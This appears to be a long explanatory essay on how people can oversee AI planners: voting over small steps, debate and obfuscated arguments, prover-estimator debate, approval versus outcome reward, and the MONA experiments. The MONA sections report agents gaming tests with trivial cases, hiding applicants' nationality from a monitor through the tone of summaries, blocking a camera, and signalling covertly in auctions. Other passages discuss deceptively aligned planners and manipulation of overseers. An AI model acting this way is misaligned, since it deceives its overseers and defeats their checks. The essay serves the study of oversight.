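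The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words). About one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 short answers. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers made it less likely that several votes on the same move would be wrong together.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. One move needed 18 votes, because some replies confused the bottom disk in a stack with the top one.

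The voting depends on very small steps. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, two calls would rarely produce the same sequence, so the system would need far more calls to get enough matching votes. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that this would make the whole task more than 10,000 times as expensive if accuracy were 99 per cent per move.

The experiment is strong evidence that small steps and voting can make an unreliable model reliable. It is much weaker evidence about planning, because the researchers supplied both the strategy and the definition of a step. They acknowledged this, and said they had tested "execution" rather than "insights", such as ideas and strategies. Language models often suggest the same strategy when asked, but the puzzle and its solution are well known.

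No human checked the moves either. Voting removes random errors, but it makes shared errors worse. If each vote has a 40 per cent chance of being right and all the wrong votes agree, the right answer wins 23 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a single vote.

Meyerson and colleagues hope that small steps will also make AI safer, since each agent knows little, can do little and is easy to audit. But an agent that sees only one move can't tell whether the whole task is harmful, so someone still has to judge the strategy. Yudkowsky raised the same worry about kind people passing slips of paper.

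In a smaller experiment, the model had to work out how to split the problem itself. One group of agents proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems and combine the answers. Other agents voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to five levels deep. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers. This is closer to planning, although multiplication also has standard methods that probably appear many times in a language model's training data.

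### Splitting work among people

Between about 2018 and 2020, the research organisation Ought ran experiments on factored cognition, in which a group solves a large problem while each person sees only a small part of it. For one experiment, Ought wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some false claims because the arguments for them contained implausible steps. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

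Splitting has worked better when people could see the whole solution and test it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, asked 30 programmers, 11 of them experts, to repair faulty programs that a language model had written for programming contests. The study took 177 hours of the programmers' combined time. Some received the original program, and others a version that a model had divided into smaller, separate functions.

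The researchers collected records of people repairing programs that had been split in different ways. They scored each split by how many tests the program passed over the course of the repair, so a split scored well if it led to a good program quickly. The programmers also explained what had helped or hindered them. The researchers then put examples from these records into prompts that had language models criticise a proposed split, improve it and choose the best version.

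| Result | Original program | Program split by the trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that experts repaired completely | 56.7% | 90% |
| Programs that non-experts repaired completely | 30% | 63.3% |
| Time for non-experts' programs to pass 68% of tests on average | 40 minutes | 12 minutes |

Non-experts using the system did about as well as experts working without it. Splitting problems into parts made little difference on easy problems but a large difference on hard ones. For one problem, the system put two special cases into separate functions, and people quickly noticed that a third case was missing.

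However, people were bad at recognising a helpful split in advance. When they guessed which of two splits would help more, they were right 49.5 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, was right 62.5 per cent of the time after seeing examples from the repair records, and GPT-4 did better still. A machine can therefore learn to choose the splits, which partly addresses the worry that people will divide a problem in the wrong places.

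The study concerns checking and repair more than planning from scratch. The model had already written a complete program, and the system rearranged it without changing what the program did. The programmers could also run tests, which a manager reviewing a ten-year plan can't do. Still, the study shows that people can supervise harder work if a machine arranges it for them, even when the machine can't get the work right by itself.

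### Insight that may not split

Alex Zhu raised a harder case in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). Srinivasa Ramanujan was an Indian mathematician famous for finding results that he seemed unable to explain. Christiano hoped that HCH, his tree of people consulting copies of themselves, would have all the knowledge of any AI it oversaw, so that the AI could not use knowledge its overseers lacked. Zhu doubted that people who explained every step to each other in words could reproduce the intuitions of an AI that thought like Ramanujan.

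One of his examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right, and the task is to find x and n. Ramanujan quickly answered with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on, which solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When someone asked how he did it, he said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction and had then asked himself which one.

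Another participant thought that people exaggerated how mysterious this was. The two sums are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2, which can be rewritten as

(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1

This is a Pell equation, which mathematicians solve with continued fractions. An experienced mathematician could make that connection within a minute. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288. The participant also cited Bruce Berndt, who had proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step. Even Ramanujan's famous remark that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways came from an earlier notebook.

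This makes the example less mysterious, but it doesn't fully answer Zhu. People can write down the steps after someone has noticed the Pell equation, but noticing it takes years of practice. A helper who sees only a small part of a problem for a short time might never notice it. Either someone in the tree must already have that expertise, or the tree must somehow rebuild it from simpler steps.

According to another reply in the same discussion, HCH might have to take the AI's reasoning apart, work out why it works, and then reason the same way. Taking a tangled computation apart might require far more computing than running it, especially if it required new theories, whereas Christiano had assumed that HCH would need only a modest multiple of the computing the AI itself uses. If HCH needed far more, the supervised system would be safe but would require far too much computing to be competitive.

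Zhu accepted that people can check Ramanujan's results step by step, and mathematicians have proved most of them. His objection is therefore more serious for a human-emulating planner, which has to reproduce the insight, than for a supervised planner, which can take the insight from any source and ask people to check the result. People can also reasonably trust an intuition that has often been right. That trust becomes a problem when the intuition supports plans that nobody can check, because a system could give good answers only until people trusted it.

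### Debate and the hidden flaw

If nobody can check a whole plan, an overseer might ask two AI systems to argue about it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two agents take turns making short statements and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. An agent that defends a bad plan should lose, because its opponent can point to the flaw.

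The 20-disk puzzle shows how much work this could save. Suppose one debater claims that a plan moves the whole stack in 1,048,575 moves. It states where the disks will be halfway through, and the opponent chooses the half it thinks contains a mistake. The first debater then states where the disks will be at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds only one move is left, which a person can check in a few seconds.

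The original debate paper proved that a similar procedure lets a judge with limited computing power settle any problem in PSPACE. Classical planning is in PSPACE, so a debate could in principle settle whether any classical planning problem has a plan, even when the plan is far too long to read. But the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the puzzle, for example, the opponent must always know which half contains the mistake.

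*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The researchers fixed several problems with the rules. One was that a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning suited the argument. They dealt with this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of that debater, without telling the copy which part of the argument was now in dispute.

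Researchers studying debate couldn't fix the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is false.

Prime numbers provide a simple example. Suppose a debater argues that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. (Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90.) The opponent only has to find the factor 83 to show that the second claim is false. But if the number has more than 600 digits and is the product of two enormous primes, a standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime without revealing the factors. The opponent then knows that one of the two claims is false but can't tell which. If it could always tell which half of the range contained the factor, it could find the factor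 by halving the range about 1,000 times, but nobody knows how to do that with ordinary computers.

The judge sees a series of plausible claims, almost all of them true, just as in an honest argument, and the opponent can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate, because an honest debater could explain why testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard. But they found arguments with the same structure for every physics question they studied, and in those cases they saw no easy way to tell which side was honest.

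In their recipe for such an argument, the dishonest debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It defends this claim with another of the same kind, and repeats this many times. Eventually it either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything. The debater doesn't know which assumptions are false, so questioning it won't reveal them.

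Checking random steps helps only if the argument is short or has many flaws. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 100 random steps has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Honest arguments were also long, and one in a physics debate had about 30 parts before the researchers had expanded even half of it. Judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single part to favour the honest side, which the researchers considered unrealistic. Even that may not be enough, because if 100 independent steps each have a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37 per cent.

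Barnes and Christiano concluded that, when the honest debater has limited computing power, people can trust only the conclusions it has enough power to verify. This removes most of the original proof's apparent advantage. In planning, the overseer is again largely limited to plans short enough to check action by action. They also observed that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent sure of something they cannot prove to a layperson in small steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly points out that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a human could judge is too long to write out.

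### Debating without having to find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a debate in which the honest opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. An estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice chooses a claim and argues that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She then breaks that claim into parts, and Bob estimates their probabilities. They continue until a human can judge a claim directly.

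In each round, Alice gains points if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she gets it wrong. The size of the error determines how many points she gains or loses. To win, she has to find an estimate of Bob's that is wrong, not just present an argument he can't refute.

Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob can say that one claim is false, with each equally likely to be the one, so he rejects the conclusion but gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice says that 90 per cent is too low for one of the claims, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Since she can't identify the false claim, her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the hidden flaw doesn't help her.

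#### The theorem and the stability assumption

The method works only if Alice can make a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small errors in its parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds of them did, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each positive study has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, but the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead depends on 100 claims that must all be true, and one chosen at random is false, each claim has only a 1 per cent chance of being false, but the conclusion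 is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

With d levels of debate, the main theorem has two parts:

- If Alice knows the answers and has a stable argument, she can expect to score at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average score to at most (the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a small margin.

For example, if ρ is 2 and there are three levels, an honest Alice can expect a score of at least 1/16, or 0.0625. If she answers only 60 per cent of questions correctly, the right Bob limits her average score to 0.0375 plus the margin. Training that rewards high scores should therefore push her towards correct answers. Bob can limit her score with a strategy that isn't vastly more complex than hers, although a smaller margin or more claims in each round makes it more complex. Its complexity grows with 2^(3q),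 where q is the number of claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

The second part of the theorem holds even if Alice's argument is unstable, so the method fails safely, but it does this by rejecting good arguments as well as bad ones. If Alice knows that a plan will work but can explain it only through an unstable argument, she loses. This limits the method's capability, and the loss may be large for plans in which every step has to succeed.

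The 20-disk puzzle is such a plan. Each time a debater splits the moves in half, both halves must be correct, so ρ is 2. With 20 levels, the guaranteed honest score is only 1/2^21, about one in two million. Training would need roughly a million debates to get a useful signal, about as many as there are moves to check. A firm that needs any six of its nine suppliers has a much more stable plan. The plan fails only if at least four suppliers do, so ρ is 2.25, compared with 9 if the firm needed all nine.

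Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proofs that a computer can check for exact reasoning, such as mathematics, and keeping debate for conclusions based on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Real plans often involve both kinds of reasoning. For example, a building project may have plenty of evidence for its budget but still depend on a single permit.

The first version of the paper, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, had an error in its main theorem caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and a July 2026 revision lists them as authors. The theorem still shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof uses the true answers to construct him, so developers would have to find him by ordinary training. The guarantee concerns average scores, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular plan. It also doesn't protect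 against errors that human judges consistently make.

### A supervisor that knows what the planner knows

An overseer could also rely on an AI that learns the same things as the planner. Christiano described such an arrangement in a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Developers would train a planning AI by picking some of its decisions at random and asking people to evaluate them with help from a supervisor AI. If the evaluations are good enough, any action the planner knows people would object to will predictably get a low score.

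Alfour pointed out that the planner might eventually have to propose complex and dangerous plans unlike any that developers could safely include in its training. He asked how the supervisor could evaluate such plans. Christiano asked why the planner's abilities would extend to these plans when the supervisor's didn't. Alfour gave several ways a planner might become more capable, but Christiano didn't think they explained why the supervisor would fall behind.

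Christiano's answer depends on how closely the planner and the supervisor are connected. Both would be outputs of the same neural network and would learn from the same data. Training would reward the planner when people, with AI help, judged the consequences of its plans to be good, and reward the supervisor when they judged its answers to be accurate. Alfour gave the example of a planner that uses a calculator. Christiano replied that the supervisor could give this a lower rating if it looked risky, and that if the planner used the calculator anyway, both would see the result.

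This is a good reply to the claim that a supervisor must be less capable than the planner it supervises. It also suggests that supervision could take fairly little extra work, since developers wouldn't have to build a second model of the world. But the supervisor's answers don't automatically reflect the knowledge in a shared network. Christiano said his own research focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands the consequences of a plan, but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding when it answers questions.

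Suppose the network has learned that a contract will prevent a firm from replacing its management software. The planner can use this fact to choose the contract. The supervisor has to put the fact into words, and training rewards it for answers that people judge accurate. If people can't tell whether the contract has this effect, an answer that merely sounds right may score as well as a true one. The supervisor can therefore fail to warn anyone even when it has the information needed to evaluate the plan.

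Christiano thought supervision could also fail if training produced a planner that behaved well only so that it could pursue its own aims later. Such a planner might get high scores throughout training, so better evaluations of its ordinary plans wouldn't necessarily expose it.

Alfour's deeper concern was that a planner doesn't do all its thinking inside one network. It may write notes, use tools and work with other AI systems, and the combined system may pursue a goal that none of its parts pursues alone. Christiano replied that this mostly shifts the problem to judging the plan's consequences. If a plan would create a dangerous larger system, the supervisor should count that danger among them. Alfour thought such consequences would become harder to foresee as the system grew more complex.

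They agreed that an AI with something as simple as a pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that it can't do alone, and that such a system could deliberately disempower humanity even if its network contained no representation of that plan. A supervisor with full access to the network would miss the plan unless it also understood the AI's notes.

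## Approving each step or rewarding the outcome, 2020–2026

An overseer who can judge a plan still has to turn her judgement into a score for training the AI. She can score each action when the AI proposes it, based on how well she expects it to turn out (approval feedback), or wait and score what happens (outcome reward).

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after long thought, then takes the one with the highest estimate. It would block its off switch only if it expected her to approve of that. It can plan far ahead, but only to the extent that she would rate far-sighted actions more highly.

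Suppose a delivery firm's planning system can choose among three plans. The first is straightforward and worth 0.8. The second is worth 0.2 but scores a perfect 1.0 by exploiting a flaw in the firm's measure of success. The third is unfamiliar and worth 0.95, but the overseer can't see why it would work.

| Plan | True value | Measured result | Overseer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
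| Exploits the measure | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Unfamiliar but good | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

A planner rewarded for the outcome picks the plan that exploits the measure, while one that relies on approval picks the honest plan and misses the extra 0.15 that the unfamiliar plan would have brought.

If the measure couldn't be exploited, outcome reward would produce the plan worth 0.95. The choice between outcome reward and approval therefore depends on the probability p that training finds a flaw in the measure. Outcome reward produces plans worth 0.95 − 0.75p on average, which is less than approval's 0.8 when p is above 20 per cent. Approval would also lead to the bad plan if the overseer rated that plan above 0.8.

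### Who has to predict the consequences

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that training agents on approval would make them much less capable, without clear safety benefits. Such training is myopic, so the overseer has to account for everything an action will lead to when giving it an immediate score.

Suppose an agent sends an email to a supplier. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can score the email zero and wait for the reply. If the reply is good, she rewards the agent then, and training passes some of the credit back to the email. With myopic training, she has to judge the email before the supplier replies.

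Ngo thought this was a severe handicap. The programmers of the Go program AlphaGo, which preceded AlphaGo Zero, only needed a rule for deciding who had won. If they had needed to understand the advantages of each move before rewarding it, he thought, the program would have taken years or decades longer to develop. The overseer would have to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. The human would then have to do the hard part of planning, which neither Kosoy nor Shah wanted.

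Rohin Shah agreed that approval would be a significant handicap if people could specify rewards correctly. But he argued that somebody has to predict long-term effects, because nobody can wait 100 years to score an action. If the agent makes the prediction, people need a reason to trust that it will choose what they would consider good, and he didn't know a good way to ensure that. Ngo accepted that plans lasting decades would need predicted scores anyway, but pointed out that many consequences appear within minutes and that developers can run most training cheaply in simulation.

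Shah suggested letting the agent finish a series of actions, then having the overseer score each one separately, knowing the results, such as how the supplier had replied. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and agreed that it would recover some of the lost capability. But it would also give the agent more opportunity to manipulate the overseer. If its first ten actions mislead her into thinking that the final result is excellent, she will reward all ten. Shah agreed that if this was the worry, the overseer should score the actions after fewer of them.

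He also questioned the assumption that the overseer must be an unaided person. With amplification or debate, a slow but more capable overseer could train a fast agent. The agent could outperform any human and find new strategies, as long as the overseer could have found them too. Ngo agreed that amplification was important, but asked why such an overseer should score actions in advance instead of rewarding results. Shah conceded that, if the agent became more capable than its overseer, myopic training probably wouldn't be much better than ordinary reinforcement learning at making it behave well.

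Shah and Ngo decided that their main disagreement was about how people judge actions. Shah thought that people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject the idea of killing one person to give organs to five others, and they do so without first predicting the results. Ngo thought that people naturally judge outcomes, and that an overseer who trained a competitive agent would have to work out the consequences of its actions in her head. Ngo's view is more convincing for planning. A dispatcher may be able to judge an ordinary delivery round by habit, but habit won't help her much with a new arrangement of depots.

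### Turning approval into a reward

Ngo also argued that approval and reward are less different than they look. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. The action leads to a new situation, s′, where the agent can choose among new actions, a′. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. The approval can then be turned into this reward:

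R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

The last term is the highest approval available in the new situation, multiplied by γ. An agent that maximises its total reward R over time chooses the same actions as one that maximises M at each step.

This follows because reinforcement learning values an action at its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action available next. If M gives the value of that next action, the amount added for the future cancels the amount the formula subtracts, leaving M(s, a).

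For example, in a two-step task with γ set to 1, the first action might have an approval of 0.8 and lead to a situation where the best action has an approval of 0.5. The reward for the first action is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The second action ends the task, so nothing is subtracted from its approval, and the best choice earns a reward of 0.5. The total is 0.8, the approval of the first action. If the agent chooses a second action with an approval of 0.4 instead, the total falls to 0.7. If it starts with an action that has an approval of 0.6, its total can't exceed 0.6.

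Reward can also be converted into approval. If people knew the correct reward function, they could calculate how much reward each action would lead to if the best possible actions followed, and use that as the approval. Both agents would need to estimate the same long-term value to choose well. Ngo concluded that myopic training doesn't stop an agent from thinking about the distant future. Shah agreed, and didn't consider preventing such thinking the main reason to use myopic training.

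The equivalence shows that two signals can lead to the same best behaviour, but not that people can supply both equally well. The converted reward contains all the overseer's judgements about individual actions, while a reward written from scratch, such as one point for each berry collected, contains none of them. Alex Turner added that, since any behaviour maximises some reward function, anyone arguing about the dangers of approval has to consider how people arrive at their scores.

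Shah added that converting approval into reward wastes information. Approval already shows which action was good, but after the conversion the agent has to learn again which action deserves credit.

### Whether mistakes in approval do less harm

Shah's main argument for approval was that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval probably won't. His example was a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person scoring each action wouldn't have approved of going in circles.

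Ngo replied with the example of an overseer who approves any action she expects to produce more berries. Gaining money and power would help the agent collect berries, so she would approve of those too. Shah answered that the overseer would object when she saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Ngo said that an equally attentive person could also add a penalty to a reward function.

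In the worst case, approving each step has no advantage over rewarding the outcome if the scores are equally accurate. Suppose a task has T steps and every score is within ε of the correct one. The total reward for a plan can then be wrong by up to εT, so an agent comparing plans may choose one that is 2εT worse than the best. With approval, the agent can lose up to 2ε on each choice, which also adds up to 2εT over the whole task.

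Shah's claim has to rest on the kinds of mistakes people make. Someone who writes a reward function can forget something once, and the agent can exploit the omission at every step without anyone looking again. To exploit approval, the agent has to keep getting high scores from an overseer who looks at each action. Turner thought many separate judgements would have to fit together to produce a dangerous plan. Ngo disagreed that they were separate, because the overseer judges every action by whether it leads to the same goal.

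This makes approval safer mainly when it makes people more attentive. Ngo accepted that it might be useful for that reason, but doubted that anyone would pay for so much supervision.

Ngo also thought that an agent could manipulate an overseer who only predicts the future. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its overseer scores each paragraph by how much it will help make the book a bestseller. The AI plans a good novel that also contains pro-AI propaganda. To score the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, finds the propaganda persuasive and gives a higher score. Ngo argued that if her predictions are too vague to include the propaganda, they will also be too vague for demanding work such as building a rocket, where she would have to know months ahead which nuts and bolts it needed.

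Evan Hubinger replied that this wouldn't apply to an AI trained to copy an amplified overseer, because its score would depend on how closely its answer matched the overseer's, not on the consequences. Ngo thought this was a reasonable exception but didn't expect copying to be competitive.

### Scoring steps and scoring answers

Because math solutions have both steps and a final answer, researchers can use them to compare process supervision, which scores the steps, with outcome supervision, which scores only the answer.

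Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared scoring each step of a model's solution with scoring only the final answer, using primary-school maths problems. Scoring only the answer produced about as many correct answers and took less work from the people providing the feedback. But a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The best system reduced wrong final answers from the previous record of 16.8 per cent to 12.7 per cent, and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent. Getting reasoning errors that low required feedback on steps or a trained model that imitated such feedback.

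*Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), used harder problems. People gave about 800,000 labels to individual steps in solutions written by a language model. The researchers trained one scoring model on these labels and another on whether the final answers were correct. For each of 500 test problems, a language model wrote 1,860 solutions, and each scoring model picked one.

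| How the system chose a solution | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Score for the steps | 78.2% |
| Score for the final answer | 72.4% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% |

Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax, meaning the method they considered safer also performed better. However, they used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the language model. They also trained the two scoring models on different sets of solutions, though scoring the steps still did better in a smaller, more controlled comparison.

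In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported success with outcome reward in *DeepSeek-R1*. To make a version called R1-Zero, the company took a model trained to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers and for following a required format, without scoring its reasoning steps. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The model learned to write longer solutions and check its own work without examples of people doing so.

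DeepSeek had also tried scoring steps and gave several reasons for abandoning it. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning or to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. Models didn't label steps well enough, and human labelling was too slow at scale. When a trained model provides the scores, the system being trained learns to exploit that model's mistakes, so developers have to use more computing power to retrain the scoring model. DeepSeek still considered step scores useful for ranking several finished answers, but thought they weren't worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

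These results are compatible. Lightman and colleagues showed that step scores help to select a good solution, and DeepSeek showed that a model can learn to write good solutions without them. In 2026 there is still a stronger case for rewarding outcomes than for approving steps when a program can check the answer. Mathematics suits outcome reward especially well because the check is immediate and the model can't change the correct answer. By contrast, a firm that moves its depots may wait ten years for the result, and the planner can influence how the firm measures it.

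### MONA

Rohin Shah returned to this question with colleagues at Google DeepMind five years after his exchange with Ngo. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method meant to prevent an agent from learning harmful plans that its overseers couldn't recognise as harmful.

The MONA paper distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. A chatbot that flatters a user needs only one reply. An agent that disables a sensor and later takes advantage of this needs at least two steps, neither of which is enough by itself. MONA is designed to prevent only multi-step reward hacking.

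#### The training rule

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected rewards later

In MONA, it learns to choose the action that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Rewards from later steps don't count, so if an agent disables a sensor now and gets a high score next week, that score doesn't reinforce the decision to disable the sensor.

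Scoring every step doesn't by itself stop an agent from learning a bad early step that raises later scores, because the agent may still learn from the total. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the same scores to agents trained with MONA and with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the two experiments with language models, each task had two steps, and the only difference between the methods was whether the score for the second step affected training on the first.

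They also proved that, in a causal diagram of training, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to make its current action look good. Lacking an incentive to control what comes later doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because an agent could pick up long-term aims in some other way or set up a hack by accident.

#### Easy tests

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but the researchers didn't tell it to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave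 room for improvement.

After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to cheat. In one problem, it had to sort a list of numbers. It wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The program was also eight characters shorter than one that called Python's sorting function, and each character reduced the score by 0.002 points. Later in training, the agent usually wrote programs that always returned the same value.

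The MONA agent called the sorting function. It scored lower during training than the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but its programs did better on tests that neither agent had written. Both agents tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the test-writing step for making the second step easier.

Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, questioned this result in an interview with David Lindner, a co-author of the paper. Filan asked why MONA didn't reward the easy tests as much as thorough ones if the easy tests were correct. Lindner thought the model scoring the tests probably also gave higher scores for thoroughness, even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He compared it to a person who can't judge a set of tests perfectly but finds ten identical ones strange. The researchers hadn't run a version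 that scored only correctness. Their result therefore depends partly on the overseer slightly preferring the honest first step, even without knowing what the dishonest one is for.

#### Hidden nationality

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to approve it, using only its summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The researchers had made up the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Comparing the applicant's income with their expenses gave the correct decision only 70 per cent of the time.

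Agents earned 1 point for each correct decision and lost 1 point for each wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored nearly 1 without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively in its summaries and then base its decisions on the tone. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it wrote that the Welsh woman had a very low debt-to-income ratio and that the English woman had very little disposable income.

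The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality on the applications. The MONA agent still scored about 0.4, the most it could get without using nationality, but the other agent's performance fell sharply.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still hid it. They thought the model probably already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, so the monitor may not have taught it to do so.

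#### The blocked camera

The third experiment used a simulated 4 × 4 grid. The agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. It received 1 point for each box it pushed in and lost 0.01 points for every step. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

Here the researchers varied how far ahead the agent planned. An agent that looked only one step ahead, with accurate approval, pushed in a single box as intended. Agents blocked the camera more often as the planning horizon grew. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. With some settings between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, agents performed well without blocking the camera even when the errors were large.

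The approval in this experiment came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. This is a good way to test what happens when later rewards stop affecting earlier actions, but it assumes away the difficulty Ngo had raised, since a real overseer wouldn't already have the perfect plan.

Another experiment, in which agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to cooperate and keep prices low. The agents tried several ways to do this, including hiding signals in their bids, but eventually returned to normal bidding.

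### Approval that depends on results

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what the agent's action causes. Farquhar and colleagues showed why with another version of the loan experiment. They gave the agent's summary to a fixed copy of the model and scored the summary by whether that copy made the right decision, instead of asking a model to judge it. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the copy responded to it. The hacking returned even though later rewards still didn't affect the agent's earlier actions.

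MONA makes one of DeepSeek's problems harder to solve. Developers can avoid paying people to label steps by having a model continue from each step and scoring the step by how often the model reaches the correct answer. MONA rules out these scores because they depend on outcomes.

The overseer can instead imagine how she would finish the task and approve actions that would help. This is one of the safest options, but it limits the agent to plans she could carry out. She can give it more freedom by predicting how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task, as long as she understands why the action would help. She could also get this prediction from a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the result. But traders might notice that a summary secretly includes information about nationality and correctly predict a high score, without telling her that the agent is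 cheating.

Lindner and Filan discussed Ngo's example of the novel in similar terms. Approval is safe if the overseer doesn't foresee that a hack will produce a high score, or if she foresees it and understands that it is a hack. It fails if she predicts the high score but misses how the agent will get it. Lindner thought this third case was less likely than the other two. Filan gave the example of an AI setting up another program or a company to pursue some target. The overseer may correctly expect the program or company to reach the target but be unable to predict what it will do on the way.

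Some results may be safe for the overseer to see. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah wrote a blog post about the paper, also called *MONA*, and a commenter there asked whether an agent that uses a computer would just learn to please its judges. Shah replied that the overseer could look at the screen immediately after each action. If she mistakenly approved a click on a restaurant's menu, she could then approve going back and clicking the booking link. He expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. He didn't say how it would compare with one trained on outcomes.

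### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can do more than copy its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that when each action's approval equals the result expected if an expert took over afterward, the best MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose a dispatcher would normally drive a round in 100 kilometres, but sees that she could finish in 95 if the van went to a different stop first. The agent goes to that stop, then looks for another improvement at the next one. Its route can't be longer than 95 kilometres, and it may be shorter than any she would have planned.

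They also proved that MONA finds the best possible plan if approval is perfect. But perfect approval requires an overseer who can work out the long-term value of every action, which is the requirement Ngo objected to. Together the two proofs show that an agent can choose better actions than its overseer would, but only to the extent that she can recognise better actions.

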